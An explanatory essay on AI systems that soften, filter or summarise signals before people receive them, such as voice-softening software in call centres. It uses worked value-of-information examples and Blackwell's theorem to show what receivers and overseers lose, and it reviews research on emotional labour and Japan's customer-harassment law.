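# AI intermediaries that alter what people perceive, and the information oversight loses

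## What an AI intermediary is

An AI intermediary is an artificial intelligence system that changes, selects or restates a signal before a person receives it. Examples include call-centre software that makes an angry caller sound calm, an email service that condenses a morning's mail into a briefing, and a program that summarises for a human reviewer what other AI systems did overnight. Such tools can spare workers abuse and save readers time. But people whose job is to judge the original evidence receive the system's version instead, and may not know that anything has changed.

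### One call

SoftBank (2026), the Japanese telecoms company, sells SoftVoice, a system that alters callers' tone but keeps their words. Suppose a customer calls a company for the third time about a refund, shouting, and software like this sits between the phone line and the operator's headset. It removes the anger from his voice, so the operator hears a calm man with a billing question and logs a routine request. A month later the customer has hired a lawyer, and when a manager asks the operator why she did not escalate the call, she truthfully answers that he did not sound upset.

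The customer is the source, and his unaltered voice is the original signal. The software is the intermediary. The operator is the receiver, and the sound from the headset is the delivered signal. The filter is the rule that turns the original signal into the delivered one, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a model learned it from data. The manager is an overseer, a person who must judge, correct or stop someone else's conduct. The controller of the filter is whoever can set it, change it or switch it off. In a call centre that is probably the employer, within limits the vendor has built in.

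One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who picks which sounds her headphones let through is both receiver and controller. In the refund call, the operator may have no way to turn the filter off, and the manager may not know it exists. A manager who doesn't know will judge the operator as if she had heard the customer's real tone. The customer also assumes she heard him shouting, so he thinks the company knows he is furious. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025), which deals with text chats where AI transforms each person's messages, describes the result as separate subjective environments instead of one shared world. The refund call is a one-sided case, since the software alters only what the operator hears.

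### On whose behalf?

The nearest research field is AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined it, in terms later papers still quote, as communication between people in which an AI system "operates on behalf of a communicator" by editing, adding to or writing a message to achieve one of the communicator's goals. They had in mind tools such as auto-correct and Gmail's suggested replies, and compared the system to an agent carrying out a task that a person, the principal, has delegated. Cases differ in how much the system changes, which medium it works in, what goal it optimises for, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver.

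Research since then has focused on messages that senders wrote with AI help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) sorts most of the experiments into two threads, one on how recipients judge people who use AI and one on how AI changes what senders write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an early finding that suggested replies, which tended to be cheerful, raised people's trust in their conversation partners. By contrast, *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which recipients trusted a text less when they believed AI wrote it, and trusted the sender less when they learned that AI had helped. This research concerns what recipients think of senders and mostly does not address what recipients can no longer find out.

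In the refund call, the software does not act on behalf of the customer, who presumably wants his anger to be heard. The definition could still apply if the software acts for the operator, since Hancock and colleagues left room for tools on the receiver's side, such as one that assesses whether a sender is lying, and expected more such tools. But it was the operator's employer, who is not on the call, that bought the software and chose its settings.

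The definition can reasonably be defended here, but only by treating the operator and her employer as a single party. On this reading, the operator speaks for the company, so the company is the communicator and the software works for it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* treats teachers in roughly this way: a teacher who uses AI to write to parents speaks for the school. But the operator's interests and her employer's can differ over how much she hears. She may want a quieter shift, or she may want to hear everything because the manager will blame her for what she misses.

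Two kinds of case still fall outside the definition. Hancock and colleagues deliberately excluded email filters, news-feed ranking and other classifiers, because a concept wide enough to include them would be too large to guide research. That is sensible for a research programme, but someone who has to act on complaints loses at least as much when a classifier hides one as when a voice filter softens it. The second kind involves sources who never composed a message, or who are not people. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) studied AI-written summaries of sensor data about older adults, which were sent to relatives living elsewhere. The paper classes this as AI-mediated communication, which already stretches the word "message". When a model condenses an AI agent's log for a human reviewer, the communication is no longer "between people".

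The wider notion of an AI intermediary therefore requires only a signal, a person who will receive it, and an AI system that changes, selects or restates the signal on the way, based on what the signal means or what kind of thing it is. It doesn't require a communicator, so we have to establish case by case whose interests the system serves.

### Eight operations

Intermediaries process signals in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone who relies on the result. A useful test is whether the receiver could reconstruct the original from the delivered signal. This is possible only if the receiver knows how the intermediary changed the signal and no two originals would have produced the same result, and most operations don't meet both conditions.

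An AI intermediary can remove part of a signal. In *Semantic Hearing*, Veluri, Itani and colleagues (2023) built a headset that can let speech through to the wearer while blocking the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The wearer can't tell from the delivered sound whether the vacuum cleaner is still running.

Softening, as in the refund call, makes a signal less forceful but keeps its content. When the operator hears a calm voice in her headset, the caller may have been calm or shouting. She cannot tell which unless the caller's words make it clear, and she has no particular reason to wonder.

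Covering hides something but leaves a noticeable mark, like a bleep over an insult or a blur over part of a photograph. The receiver cannot reconstruct what was hidden, but she knows that something was, and roughly how much, so she can ask about it. This makes covering much more acceptable than an equally strong softening that leaves no mark.

An AI intermediary can reword what someone wrote. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI system paraphrased a dissenting group member's message and posted the paraphrase as its own. This deliberately kept the others from knowing who had objected, to protect people who would otherwise stay quiet. Rewording can also remove information unintentionally. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) examines whether everyday AI rewriting wears away the habits of punctuation, rhythm and small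 words that distinguish one writer from another.

An AI intermediary can also lose the writer's position. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a language model write an argument for a given stance, on a five-step scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A second call to the same model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then tried to identify the stance. Over 112 debate topics, the best of nine models in its default set-up recovered the original stance 69% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between stances, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovering strong agreement in 99.6% of trials and plain agreement in 14.7%. These figures are for a model doing both the writing and the reading, and a human reader might do better. However, a small comparison with human readers, on one topic, suggests that some of the drift arises in the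 writing.

Translation is rewording across languages, and the receiver usually couldn't check the original even if she had it. Hancock and colleagues cite Google Translate as a tool that serves both sides of a conversation. Translating the text back into the original language produces a plausible sentence, but it may not be the one the speaker used. Machine-translated text often carries a notice, which at least lets readers attribute an odd phrase to the machine.

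Readers generally can't reconstruct the original from a summary, because the summary is shorter. For example, many different weeks in an older woman's home could produce the same reassuring paragraph for her daughter.

Reordering is the exception, because a receiver who still has every item can sort the list by date and recover the original. In practice, systems that reorder items tend to remove some too. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents AI Inbox, a feature that helps people prioritise and also filters out what Google calls clutter. Android Authority's reviewer (2026) liked the feature mainly for what it removed, and found that it draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so mail that Gmail has sorted under Promotions or Social never appears in it.

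Enhancing adds to the signal or strengthens part of it. Facebook researchers have trained systems to replace closed eyes with open ones in photographs, which Hancock and colleagues think many people would find acceptable. The viewer cannot recover the original eyes from the edited photograph. Turning up the volume is a milder change, and a receiver who knows the setting could in principle undo it. *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (Oh, Itani and colleagues, 2026) presents Aurchestra, a headset system that lets the wearer set a separate volume for each kind of sound.

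### Advisers and plain channels

An adviser adds a recommendation, and the person advised can still examine the evidence. Suppose the call centre had instead bought a display that flashes "caller angry" while the operator hears the caller's unaltered voice. If the display is wrong, the operator can hear that it is. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for senders, between AI that composes a message and AI that only suggests what to address and leaves people to write their own words.

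Whether an AI system is an adviser or an intermediary depends on how people use it as well as on its design. AI Inbox leaves the ordinary inbox in place, so it is an adviser to a reader who checks both. It becomes an intermediary when the reader stops opening the ordinary inbox. Software that flags calls is also an intermediary for a manager who listens only to the flagged ones, however the vendor describes it.

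A plain channel, such as a telephone line, also loses information. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, note that a telephone channel works very well with frequencies up to about 4,000 cycles per second, although the human voice goes higher. The line cuts off the higher frequencies for every caller, whatever they are saying. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Weaver compared the theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who pays no attention to whether a telegram is sad or joyous. A voice filter that detects anger, by contrast, responds to what the speaker expresses.

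European law uses a similar test. Under Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a "mere conduit" is not liable for what it transmits as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information.

An intermediary does not necessarily lose more information than a channel does. A bad phone line can make a caller unintelligible, while SoftVoice keeps every word. But a bad line affects callers whether or not they are angry, and the operator can hear that the line is bad.

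### Three test cases

Ordinary noise-cancelling headphones fall outside the definition because, as Veluri and colleagues point out, they treat all sounds alike. They pick up outside sound through microphones and play an opposing signal that cancels it. Veluri and colleagues' own headset meets the definition because it recognises twenty classes of sound, including sirens, speech and crying babies, and lets the wearer choose which to hear.

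Aurchestra shows how such a filter works and how much the wearer controls. The microphones receive a mixture, *x* = *s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ + *n*, in which each *s* is a class of sound the wearer has selected and *n* is everything else. The system aims to deliver *v*₁*s*₁ + … + *v*ₖ*s*ₖ, where each *v* is a volume the wearer has set and *n* is left out. The formula in Oh and colleagues also averages the left and right channels, so a wearer who asks to hear car horns loses the difference between the ears that tells her which side the car is on. (The 2023 headset kept that difference, and its users could locate sounds with a median error of 22.5 degrees.) The wearer can choose only from a menu that the designers control. A detector identifies which classes are present, with 93.2% accuracy when five sounds overlap, and lists only those, so a sound it misses does not appear as an option.

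A learned spam filter is also an intermediary, although Hancock and colleagues would exclude it. It selects messages by what they appear to be, and the inbox shows no gap where a message would have been. Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam* advises staff and students to check the spam folder because the filter sometimes catches genuine mail. The user can move such a message back to the inbox, whereas the operator cannot restore a softened voice. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, Gmail permanently deletes the contents of the spam folder after 30 days.

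A human interpreter meets every condition except being an AI system. She restates everything, and the people who depend on her mostly cannot check her work, so courts, where her rendition becomes the record, bind her with rules. Standards published by U.S. Courts require her to interpret "without altering, omitting, or adding anything" and to correct any error she discovers. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court* adds that she must not change the speaker's style, tone or intention, though she should avoid word-for-word interpretation where it would sound unnatural.

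Tone complicates the comparison. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* contrasts court interpreters with conference interpreters, who adopt the speaker's delivery, tone and convictions. The two documents may be consistent, since an interpreter can convey a witness's fury through word choice without shouting. If so, a court interpreter keeps the content but leaves out the anger in the voice, much as SoftVoice does. But when a witness pauses for the interpreter, everyone in the courtroom has already heard his voice, while the operator hears only what comes through the headset.

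## When a filter removes information that matters

The operator in the refund call needed to know how angry the customer was, and the software had removed the evidence. If a company rule had required her to escalate any third call about the same refund, she would have escalated his regardless of how he sounded, and the softening would have done no harm. Decision theorists distinguish harmful losses from harmless ones by comparing the best decisions a person could make with and without a signal.

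### What a signal is worth

Consider a call centre where 20% of calls hide a severe fault. Among callers with a severe fault, 70% sound angry, and among the others 20% do. The operator can escalate a call, which costs 1, or log it as routine, which costs nothing unless the fault is severe, in which case it costs 6. The figures are invented, and the unit is the cost of one escalation. For now, suppose that the callers' words reveal nothing about the fault. A hundred typical calls then look like this:

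| | Sounds angry | Sounds calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fault | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No severe fault | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All calls | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An operator who cannot hear tone has to treat every call alike. The expected loss per call is 1.00 if she escalates them all and 0.20 × 6 = 1.20 if she logs them all, so she should escalate them all.

An operator who hears the true tone can do better. Of the 30 angry callers, 14 (47%) have a severe fault. Logging a call from an angry caller has an average loss of 14/30 × 6 = 2.80, while escalating it has a loss of 1, so she escalates it. Of the 70 calm callers, 6 (8.6%) have a severe fault. Logging a call from a calm caller has an average loss of 0.51, so she logs it. (Escalating is better when the chance of a severe fault is above one in six.) Over 100 calls, her total loss is 30 from escalations plus 6 × 6 = 36 from missed faults, or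 0.66 per call.

The value of the callers' tone is the difference, 1.00 − 0.66 = 0.34 per call. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the general definition:

*v*(*S*) = *L*₀ − min E[*L*(*Y*, *δ*(*S*))]

Here *Y* is the truth, *S* is the signal, *δ* is a rule that assigns an action to each signal, and *L* is the loss. *L*₀ is the smallest expected loss without a signal, and the minimum is over all rules. Another common measure is the buying price, the most a person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces this measure to Howard in the 1960s. For a company that cares only about average cost, the buying price is also 0.34 per call.

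The value of a signal can't be negative, because a person who gains nothing from it can ignore it. I. J. Good published the classic proof in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected 1931 forerunner of Good's proof.

But an informative signal can still have zero value. If a missed fault cost only 2, the operator should log even the angry calls, since 0.47 × 2 is less than the 1 that an escalation costs. If it cost 12, she should escalate even the calm ones. Tone helps her only if a missed fault costs between about 2.1 and 11.7 times as much as an escalation.

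The operator also hears the caller's words, so when the software softens his voice, she loses only the marginal value of tone, which is the value of words and tone together minus the value of words alone. If a caller says plainly that his boiler is leaking gas, his tone adds almost nothing. But Amin and colleagues show that a signal's marginal value can also be far larger than its value alone. In their medical example, a doctor's observations and an AI system's assessment are each too weak to justify treating a rare disease, but together they are strong enough. Something similar could happen with a caller whose words are slightly odd and whose voice is slightly desperate. SoftBank's filter keeps every word, which is some reassurance but doesn't guarantee that the operator will still have the information she needs.

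We can now define decision-relevant information as information whose loss would raise the smallest achievable expected loss in some decision.

### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose the company's software softens a random half of the angry voices. This is a garbling, a transformation that depends only on the signal and on chance. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, illustrate the idea with a laboratory technician who sometimes enters the wrong test result in a patient's file. The technician knows nothing about the patient except the result, so his errors cannot add information about the disease.

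In symbols, let *σ*(*s*|*θ*) be the probability of the original signal *s* when the truth is *θ*. Let *K*(*s*′|*s*) be the probability that the filter turns *s* into the delivered signal *s*′. Then the delivered signal has probabilities

*σ*′(*s*′|*θ*) = Σ *K*(*s*′|*s*) *σ*(*s*|*θ*),

where the sum is over all original signals *s*. What makes this a garbling is that *θ* does not appear in *K*.

This filter makes an angry voice sound calm half the time (*K*(calm|angry) = 0.5) and leaves calm voices unchanged (*K*(calm|calm) = 1). Callers with a severe fault now sound angry 35% of the time instead of 70%, and other callers 10% instead of 20%. Out of 100 calls, the operator hears 15 angry voices, 7 of them with a severe fault, and 85 calm ones, 13 of them with a severe fault. The chance of a severe fault when the voice is calm is 15.3%, still just below one in six, so she continues to log calm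 calls. Her loss is 15 from escalations and 13 × 6 = 78 from missed faults, or 0.93 per call. Hearing the caller's tone now reduces her loss by only 0.07 per call.

If the software softens every angry voice, all callers sound calm and the chance of a severe fault is 20% on every call. An operator who knows about the filter escalates every call, as she would if she couldn't hear tone at all, and loses 1.00 per call.

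The statistician David Blackwell proved that this pattern holds for every decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his result as the equivalence of three conditions: one signal is a garbling of another; every strategy achievable with the garbled signal is also achievable with the original; and every decision maker who updates her beliefs correctly and minimises her expected loss likes the original at least as much, whatever her prior beliefs and losses.

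Half of the proof is easy. Anyone who has the original signal could garble it herself, by tossing a coin after each angry call and pretending on heads that the caller was calm, so she can match anything that the receiver of the garbled signal can do. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for cases with two possible truths, which covers the call centre, and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with later proving it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

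*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives another equivalent condition, which is that a more informative signal spreads the receiver's beliefs further apart. With the true tone, the operator's estimate of the chance of a severe fault is either 47% or 8.6%. With half the angry voices softened, it is either 47% or 15.3%, and with all of them softened, it is always 20%. The estimates average 20% in each case, but they become less useful for telling calls apart as more voices are softened.

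The converse is that if no further processing could make the delivered signal as informative as the original, the loss matters for some possible decision. Almost every filter removes decision-relevant information in this sense, so it's more useful to ask who actually faces such a decision and how much they lose.

The theorem also doesn't rank all filters. If one filter only flattens the tone and another only muffles the words, neither output need be a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decision. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that brings in outside information. If software used the customer's repair history to decide how he should sound, the operator could learn something that wasn't in his original voice.

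### A filter the operator doesn't know about

Suppose instead that the operator doesn't know the software softens every angry voice. She assumes that every caller who sounds calm is calm, so she estimates an 8.6% chance of a severe fault on each call and logs all 100. She misses all 20 severe faults, for a loss of 20 × 6 = 120, or 1.20 per call.

| What the operator hears | Average loss per call |
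|---|---|
| True tone | 0.66 |
| Half the angry voices softened | 0.93 |
| All softened, and she knows | 1.00 |
| All softened, and she does not know | 1.20 |
| All softened, each with a label | 0.66 |

An undisclosed filter can therefore be worse than no signal. If customers had typed their complaints, she would have known she was missing their tone and escalated every case. The softened voice misleads her because she takes it as evidence that the caller is calm.

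More generally, if the software softens a share *q* of angry voices, an operator who trusts what she hears loses an expected 0.66 + 0.54*q* per call. Angry calls make up 30% of the total, and softening one saves an escalation (1.00) but adds an expected 2.80 in missed faults, a net loss of 1.80. When *q* is above about 63%, the operator loses more than the 1.00 per call she would lose by escalating everything. Below that level, disclosing the filter makes no difference, because an operator who knew about it would still log the calm-sounding calls. Above it, she would escalate every call, while an operator who didn't know would keep logging the calm-sounding ones and lose more.

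The result also depends on how large the loss from a missed fault is. If it were 4 instead of 6, an operator without tone would do best to log every call, and an operator misled by the software would do the same, each with an expected loss of 0.80. Undisclosed softening is worse than giving no tone at all only when an operator who knew she was uninformed would choose the cautious option. In this example, that requires a loss of more than 5 for a missed fault. The condition is easier to meet where missing a problem does great harm, as in medicine or safety work.

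Roel and Staab prove more general versions of these results in a model with two possible truths. A receiver who is unaware of a distortion never does better than one who is aware of it, if both start with correct beliefs. And for almost any starting belief, if the receiver acts on a signal, some hidden distortion would leave her worse off than if she ignored the signal. For example, if a missed fault means a loss of 4, a filter that made every calm caller sound angry would lead her to escalate everything and lose 1.00 instead of 0.80.

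When two receivers share the same wrong starting beliefs, the one who doesn't know about the filter can do better. Suppose two operators both think that 30% of calls hide a severe fault, when the truth is 20%, and the software softens half the angry voices. The operator who knows about the filter estimates a 24% chance of a severe fault when the voice is calm, so she escalates every call and loses 1.00 per call. The operator who doesn't know estimates 14%, logs the calm calls, and loses 0.93, because overestimating severe faults partly offsets her ignorance of the filter. It would be rash to rely on this effect, but it means that disclosing the filter works best when people also know the base rates.

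A label reading "this voice was softened" brings the loss back to 0.66. The software softens only angry voices, so the operator can read the label as "this caller is angry" and escalate. This assumes that the software detects anger without error and that the operator reads the label and acts on it, which experiments would need to test. A general notice that the line softens some voices would help much less. Like the operator who knows about the softening, she would have a loss of 1.00, and she still could not tell which calls to escalate.

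The operator might work out for herself that the filter is softening callers' voices. Without it, the chance of hearing 20 calm callers in a row is less than one in a thousand, so an experienced operator would notice within a day that something was odd. A recruit who had only worked with the filter would have nothing to compare the calls with. The filter would also be harder to notice if it softened only half the voices.

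Knowing about the filter helps a decision maker only if she is free to act on what she knows. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for a cautious decision maker with imprecise beliefs if she has to act on the signal, but not if she may ignore it. This freedom also matters in the call centre, where the probabilities are exact. If the company's script requires operators to escalate angry callers and log calm ones, full softening costs 1.20 per call even when everyone knows about it.

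### Operators with limited attention

Real operators miss things, react badly to being shouted at, and may get tired. If hearing anger makes an operator's decisions worse, removing it could improve them. This would not contradict Blackwell's theorem, which concerns ideal decision makers. Amin and colleagues describe the benefit of a signal to a real person as its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. They analyse people who treat overlapping evidence as independent and so count it twice. An informative signal can make these people's decisions worse.

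Limited attention is another reason to withhold information. The economist Herbert Simon called for "intelligent information-filtering systems" because people ignore some of what they receive. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models someone who provides information and cares only about how good the receiver's decisions are, while the receiver also cares about the effort of taking it in. In the paper's example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes moderate effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain, because the student then concentrates on the distinctions that matter most for his score. The paper also cites work on courts with examples in which juries make fewer sentencing errors when some evidence is excluded.

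However, the argument needs at least three possible truths. With only two, information is useful only for telling them apart, and full disclosure is always best. The call-centre example has only severe and non-severe faults, so hiding tone could not help the operator in this way. Hiding it might help if callers could also be about to cancel their contracts, and the operator paid so much attention to guessing who would leave that she neglected the faults.

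*Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) reports on 11,338 callers to a medical helpline in Copenhagen who rated their worry from one to five before speaking to anyone. Of the 1,500 who gave the maximum rating, 11.3% were admitted to hospital within 48 hours, compared with 5.1% of all callers. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, their odds of admission were about three times those of the least worried callers. These figures imply that 29% of the callers who were admitted had given the maximum rating, compared with 12% of those who were not. The study measured self-rated worry rather than anger in a caller's voice, but it is a real case in which a caller's emotion carries information about severity. The signal is weaker than in the invented example, where the corresponding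 figures are 70% and 20%.

Yet showing call-handlers this information did not detectably change their decisions. In *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response*, Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2019) randomized whether the rating appeared on the call-handler's screen in 11,413 calls. Call-handlers sent 53.6% of callers for a face-to-face consultation when the rating appeared and 52.5% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In interviews, call-handlers said they often missed the rating, and one described "a forest of information on the screens".

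Overload is one explanation, and it supports filtering. But some call-handlers said they could already hear worry in a caller's intonation, speed and choice of words. If so, the rating added little to what they had already heard. The trial can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, softening voices would remove the cue that call-handlers use, and a number on a crowded screen might not replace it.

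The claim that anger distorts judgement has better support. In *Complaints as starting point for vicious cycles in customer–employee-interactions*, Traut-Mattausch, Wagner and colleagues (2015) gave participants either an aggressive or a neutral complaint. The aggressive complaint made participants more closed-minded, so they discounted the customer and the customer's information and responded in a more degrading way. *Can music with prosocial lyrics heal the working world?* summarises laboratory simulations by Rafaeli and colleagues, in which dealing with verbally aggressive customers reduced people's recall, working memory and quality of work. Some of this aggression is in the words, though, so a filter that changes only tone would not remove it.

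Other findings are less favourable to filtering. *How employees respond to customer anger and sadness* reviews evidence that exposure to customers' anger can improve employees' performance on routine tasks but harms creative work. Employees may also try harder to make amends when an angry customer seems powerful. Call-handlers can neglect emotion as well as overreact to it. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* examined 54 calls about children who later spent at least a day in hospital, and found that call-handlers often ignored or interrupted worried parents with foreign accents.

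The call-centre example gives a rough idea of how strong the distortion would have to be. Suppose the operator reacts to shouting by dismissing a share *d* of angry callers, logging their calls when she should escalate them. Her loss is 0.66 + 0.54*d*, the same formula as for undisclosed softening, because dismissed and softened callers both end up in the routine pile. Softening every voice with her knowledge gives a loss of 1.00, so it improves her decisions only if she would otherwise dismiss more than 63% of angry callers. Softening every voice without telling her gives a loss of 1.20, which is never an improvement because her loss without the filter cannot exceed 1.20. A filter could do better than this if callers' words were informative and she listened to them more carefully when nobody was shouting. Still, a softened voice with a reliable label looks like the better design, since it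 could spare her the shouting without hiding that the caller is angry. These figures exclude the benefit to the operator's wellbeing, which may justify a filter even if it makes her decisions somewhat worse.

The evidence that tired operators make worse decisions is weaker. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites findings that the longer nurses work without a break, the more conservative their triage decisions become, such as arranging for callers to see someone else. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in a preregistered study of a Swedish telephone advice service, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They compared nurses about six and a half hours into a shift with nurses who had just started an overlapping one, and calls before breaks with calls after. Tired nurses did not rate calls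 as more urgent or fall back more often on their usual rating. In each main test, the data favoured no effect by a factor of more than 22.

I find this more convincing than the earlier studies, most of which had no such plan and looked for patterns afterwards. It doesn't settle the question for call centres, because the study measured how nurses rated calls, not whether the nurses were right, and didn't examine the effects of abuse.

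### Someone else's decision

A signal that is useless to the operator may matter to someone else. Suppose a missed fault costs only 2, so the operator should log every call, whatever the caller's tone. An analyst at the same company, though, counts angry calls to find out whether a new batch of products is defective. Traut-Mattausch and colleagues point out that complaints are useful feedback for improving products and services, and the analyst's count uses them without depending on any single operator's judgement.

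In a normal week with 1,000 calls, about 300 callers are angry. If the share of severe faults doubles to 40%, the number rises to about 400, far more than chance would explain. If the software softens every angry voice before the analyst's system receives the audio, the system counts zero angry callers in both weeks. If the software softens half of them, the count rises from about 150 to 200, and she can still detect the problem as long as the setting stays the same. But if a software update in the same week raised the softened share from 50% to 62.5%, the count would stay at about 150 and she would miss the defective batch, even if nobody intended to hide it.

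The company could avoid the problem by recording calls before the software alters them, regardless of what the operator hears. If it keeps only the softened audio, the analyst can't recover the missing anger, even if she learns the filter exists.

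## Emotional labour and the case for shielding workers

The call-centre figures so far include missed faults and unnecessary escalations, but not the harm that shouting does to operators. Voice filters are meant to prevent that harm, and SoftBank expected SoftVoice to reduce operators' psychological load.

The example can include this harm. Softening every angry voice, with the operator's knowledge, raises the average loss from 0.66 to 1.00 per call. Over 100 calls, that adds 34 to the total loss and spares her 30 angry callers. The filter is worth having if sparing her one angry caller is worth more than 34/30 = 1.13 escalations. If an escalation takes ten minutes of a specialist's time, the threshold is about eleven minutes of that time per angry caller. Whether the real harm is that large depends on what about an angry call wears people down.

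### Surface acting and deep acting

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on the work of flight attendants and bill collectors. The term means managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, because the job requires it. A flight attendant has to be warm to a rude passenger, and a bill collector may have to be stern with a debtor he pities.

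Workers can do this in two ways. In surface acting, an operator who is furious with a caller keeps her voice pleasant and stays furious. In deep acting, she works on the feeling itself, perhaps by reminding herself that the caller has had no heating for a week, until she feels some sympathy. The psychologist Alicia Grandey connected this distinction in 2000 to research on emotion regulation. Deep acting changes how the worker sees the situation, which changes what she feels. *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax, 2012) explains why the distinction should matter for health. Deep acting takes effort at the start, after which the worker feels what she shows, but surface acting takes effort for as long as she hides her feelings.

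Through emotional contagion, a separate process, people tend to catch the emotions of those they deal with, partly by imitating their faces and voices without noticing. An operator can therefore end a call irritable even if she never had to hide her feelings. For *AI on My Shoulder*, Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 customer-service representatives. Some said that uncivil customers worsened their own attitude or left them drained, and one admitted wanting to be rude back.

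A voice filter could reduce both problems. A caller who sounds calm gives the operator less anger to catch and less irritation to hide.

### How much harm

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled 109 studies covering about 36,600 people. Surface acting had a correlation of 0.40 with burnout and 0.38 with its main component, emotional exhaustion. The second figure means that differences in surface acting account statistically for about 14% of the variation in exhaustion, which is a lot for one feature of a job. Deep acting had a correlation of 0.02 with burnout. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), which pooled 95 studies, found that poor wellbeing had correlations between 0.39 and 0.48 with surface acting and with the gap between what workers feel and what their job requires them to show. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, pooled 175 studies and also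 found that the harm depends on the kind of acting, though the size of the harm differs between collectivist and individualist cultures.

Two less prominent results in Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues' data are more relevant to filters. Actually feeling the emotions the job requires had a correlation of only 0.05 with burnout, and of 0.35 with job satisfaction (from three studies). A good voice filter would try to help the operator feel those emotions without effort. Surface acting had a correlation of 0.48 with depersonalisation, in which workers withdraw and come to see customers as objects. An operator in that state may well stop listening to angry callers. In the earlier example, softening improved decisions only if she would otherwise dismiss more than 63% of these callers. Years of unprotected work might bring some operators to that point, though we can't tell how many from the correlation.

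It also doesn't show that surface acting causes exhaustion. Of the 109 studies, 99 were surveys. Exhausted people may lack the energy for deep acting and resort to surface acting. People prone to negative emotions also report more surface acting (a correlation of 0.36), and some of them would probably feel worn out in any job. Studies that question workers repeatedly throughout their days partly avoid this problem. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment* reviews such studies, including one that linked surface acting to insomnia and another that found only a marginal link to exhaustion.

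Research on customer mistreatment is closer to what a filter would change. Arvan, Dreibelbis and Spector (2019), in *Customer Service Stress*, pooled 72 studies with 20,701 participants and found that mistreated staff were more exhausted, thought more about quitting and gave worse service. They caution that staff who treat customers badly may provoke some of the mistreatment, so causation may run both ways. *Exploring the psychological health of emergency dispatch centre operatives* describes a survey of 48 ambulance control staff, who said about 7% of their calls were abusive. Those who took more abusive calls reported more exhaustion and anxiety, but not more depression.

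Abuse probably contributes to exhaustion, but these studies don't establish how much of the damage comes from tone, which a voice filter changes, and how much comes from words, which it leaves alone.

### Who bears the cost

Das Swain and colleagues point out that customer-service jobs are often low-paid and give staff little freedom in how to respond to mistreatment. Customers can go elsewhere and employers can replace staff, but staff can't move so easily. The University of Mississippi's *Is the Customer Always Right?* (2026) reports a study in which staff who faced rude customers were more likely to justify cutting corners or leaving.

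The argument for filters is therefore partly about fairness. If a shouting voice helps the company find severe faults, the company and its other customers benefit, but the health of one of its worst-paid employees suffers. We don't accept this elsewhere. An experienced machinist may hear that a bearing is failing, but his employer must still give him ear protection and find another way to monitor the bearing.

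Japan has made protecting workers from customer harassment a general legal duty. Semans (2026), in *Every Employer in Japan Must Now Protect Its Workers From Customer Harassment*, reports that employers from convenience-store chains to city halls have had to take protective measures since 1 October 2026. In a single year, 15% of Japanese companies experienced such harassment, according to *Survey Finds 15% of Japanese Companies Experience Customer Harassment* (2026). The law covers conduct by customers and business partners that harms the working environment and "exceeds the range considered acceptable under social norms" (quoted in Chambers' *Doing Business In*, 2026). Semans says the duty carries no direct fines and the law does not punish customers who harass workers. Gunasekara (2025), in *Customer harassment countermeasures and the obligations they create on employers in Japan*, says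 the authorities can recommend corrections and may publish the name of a company that fails in its duty.

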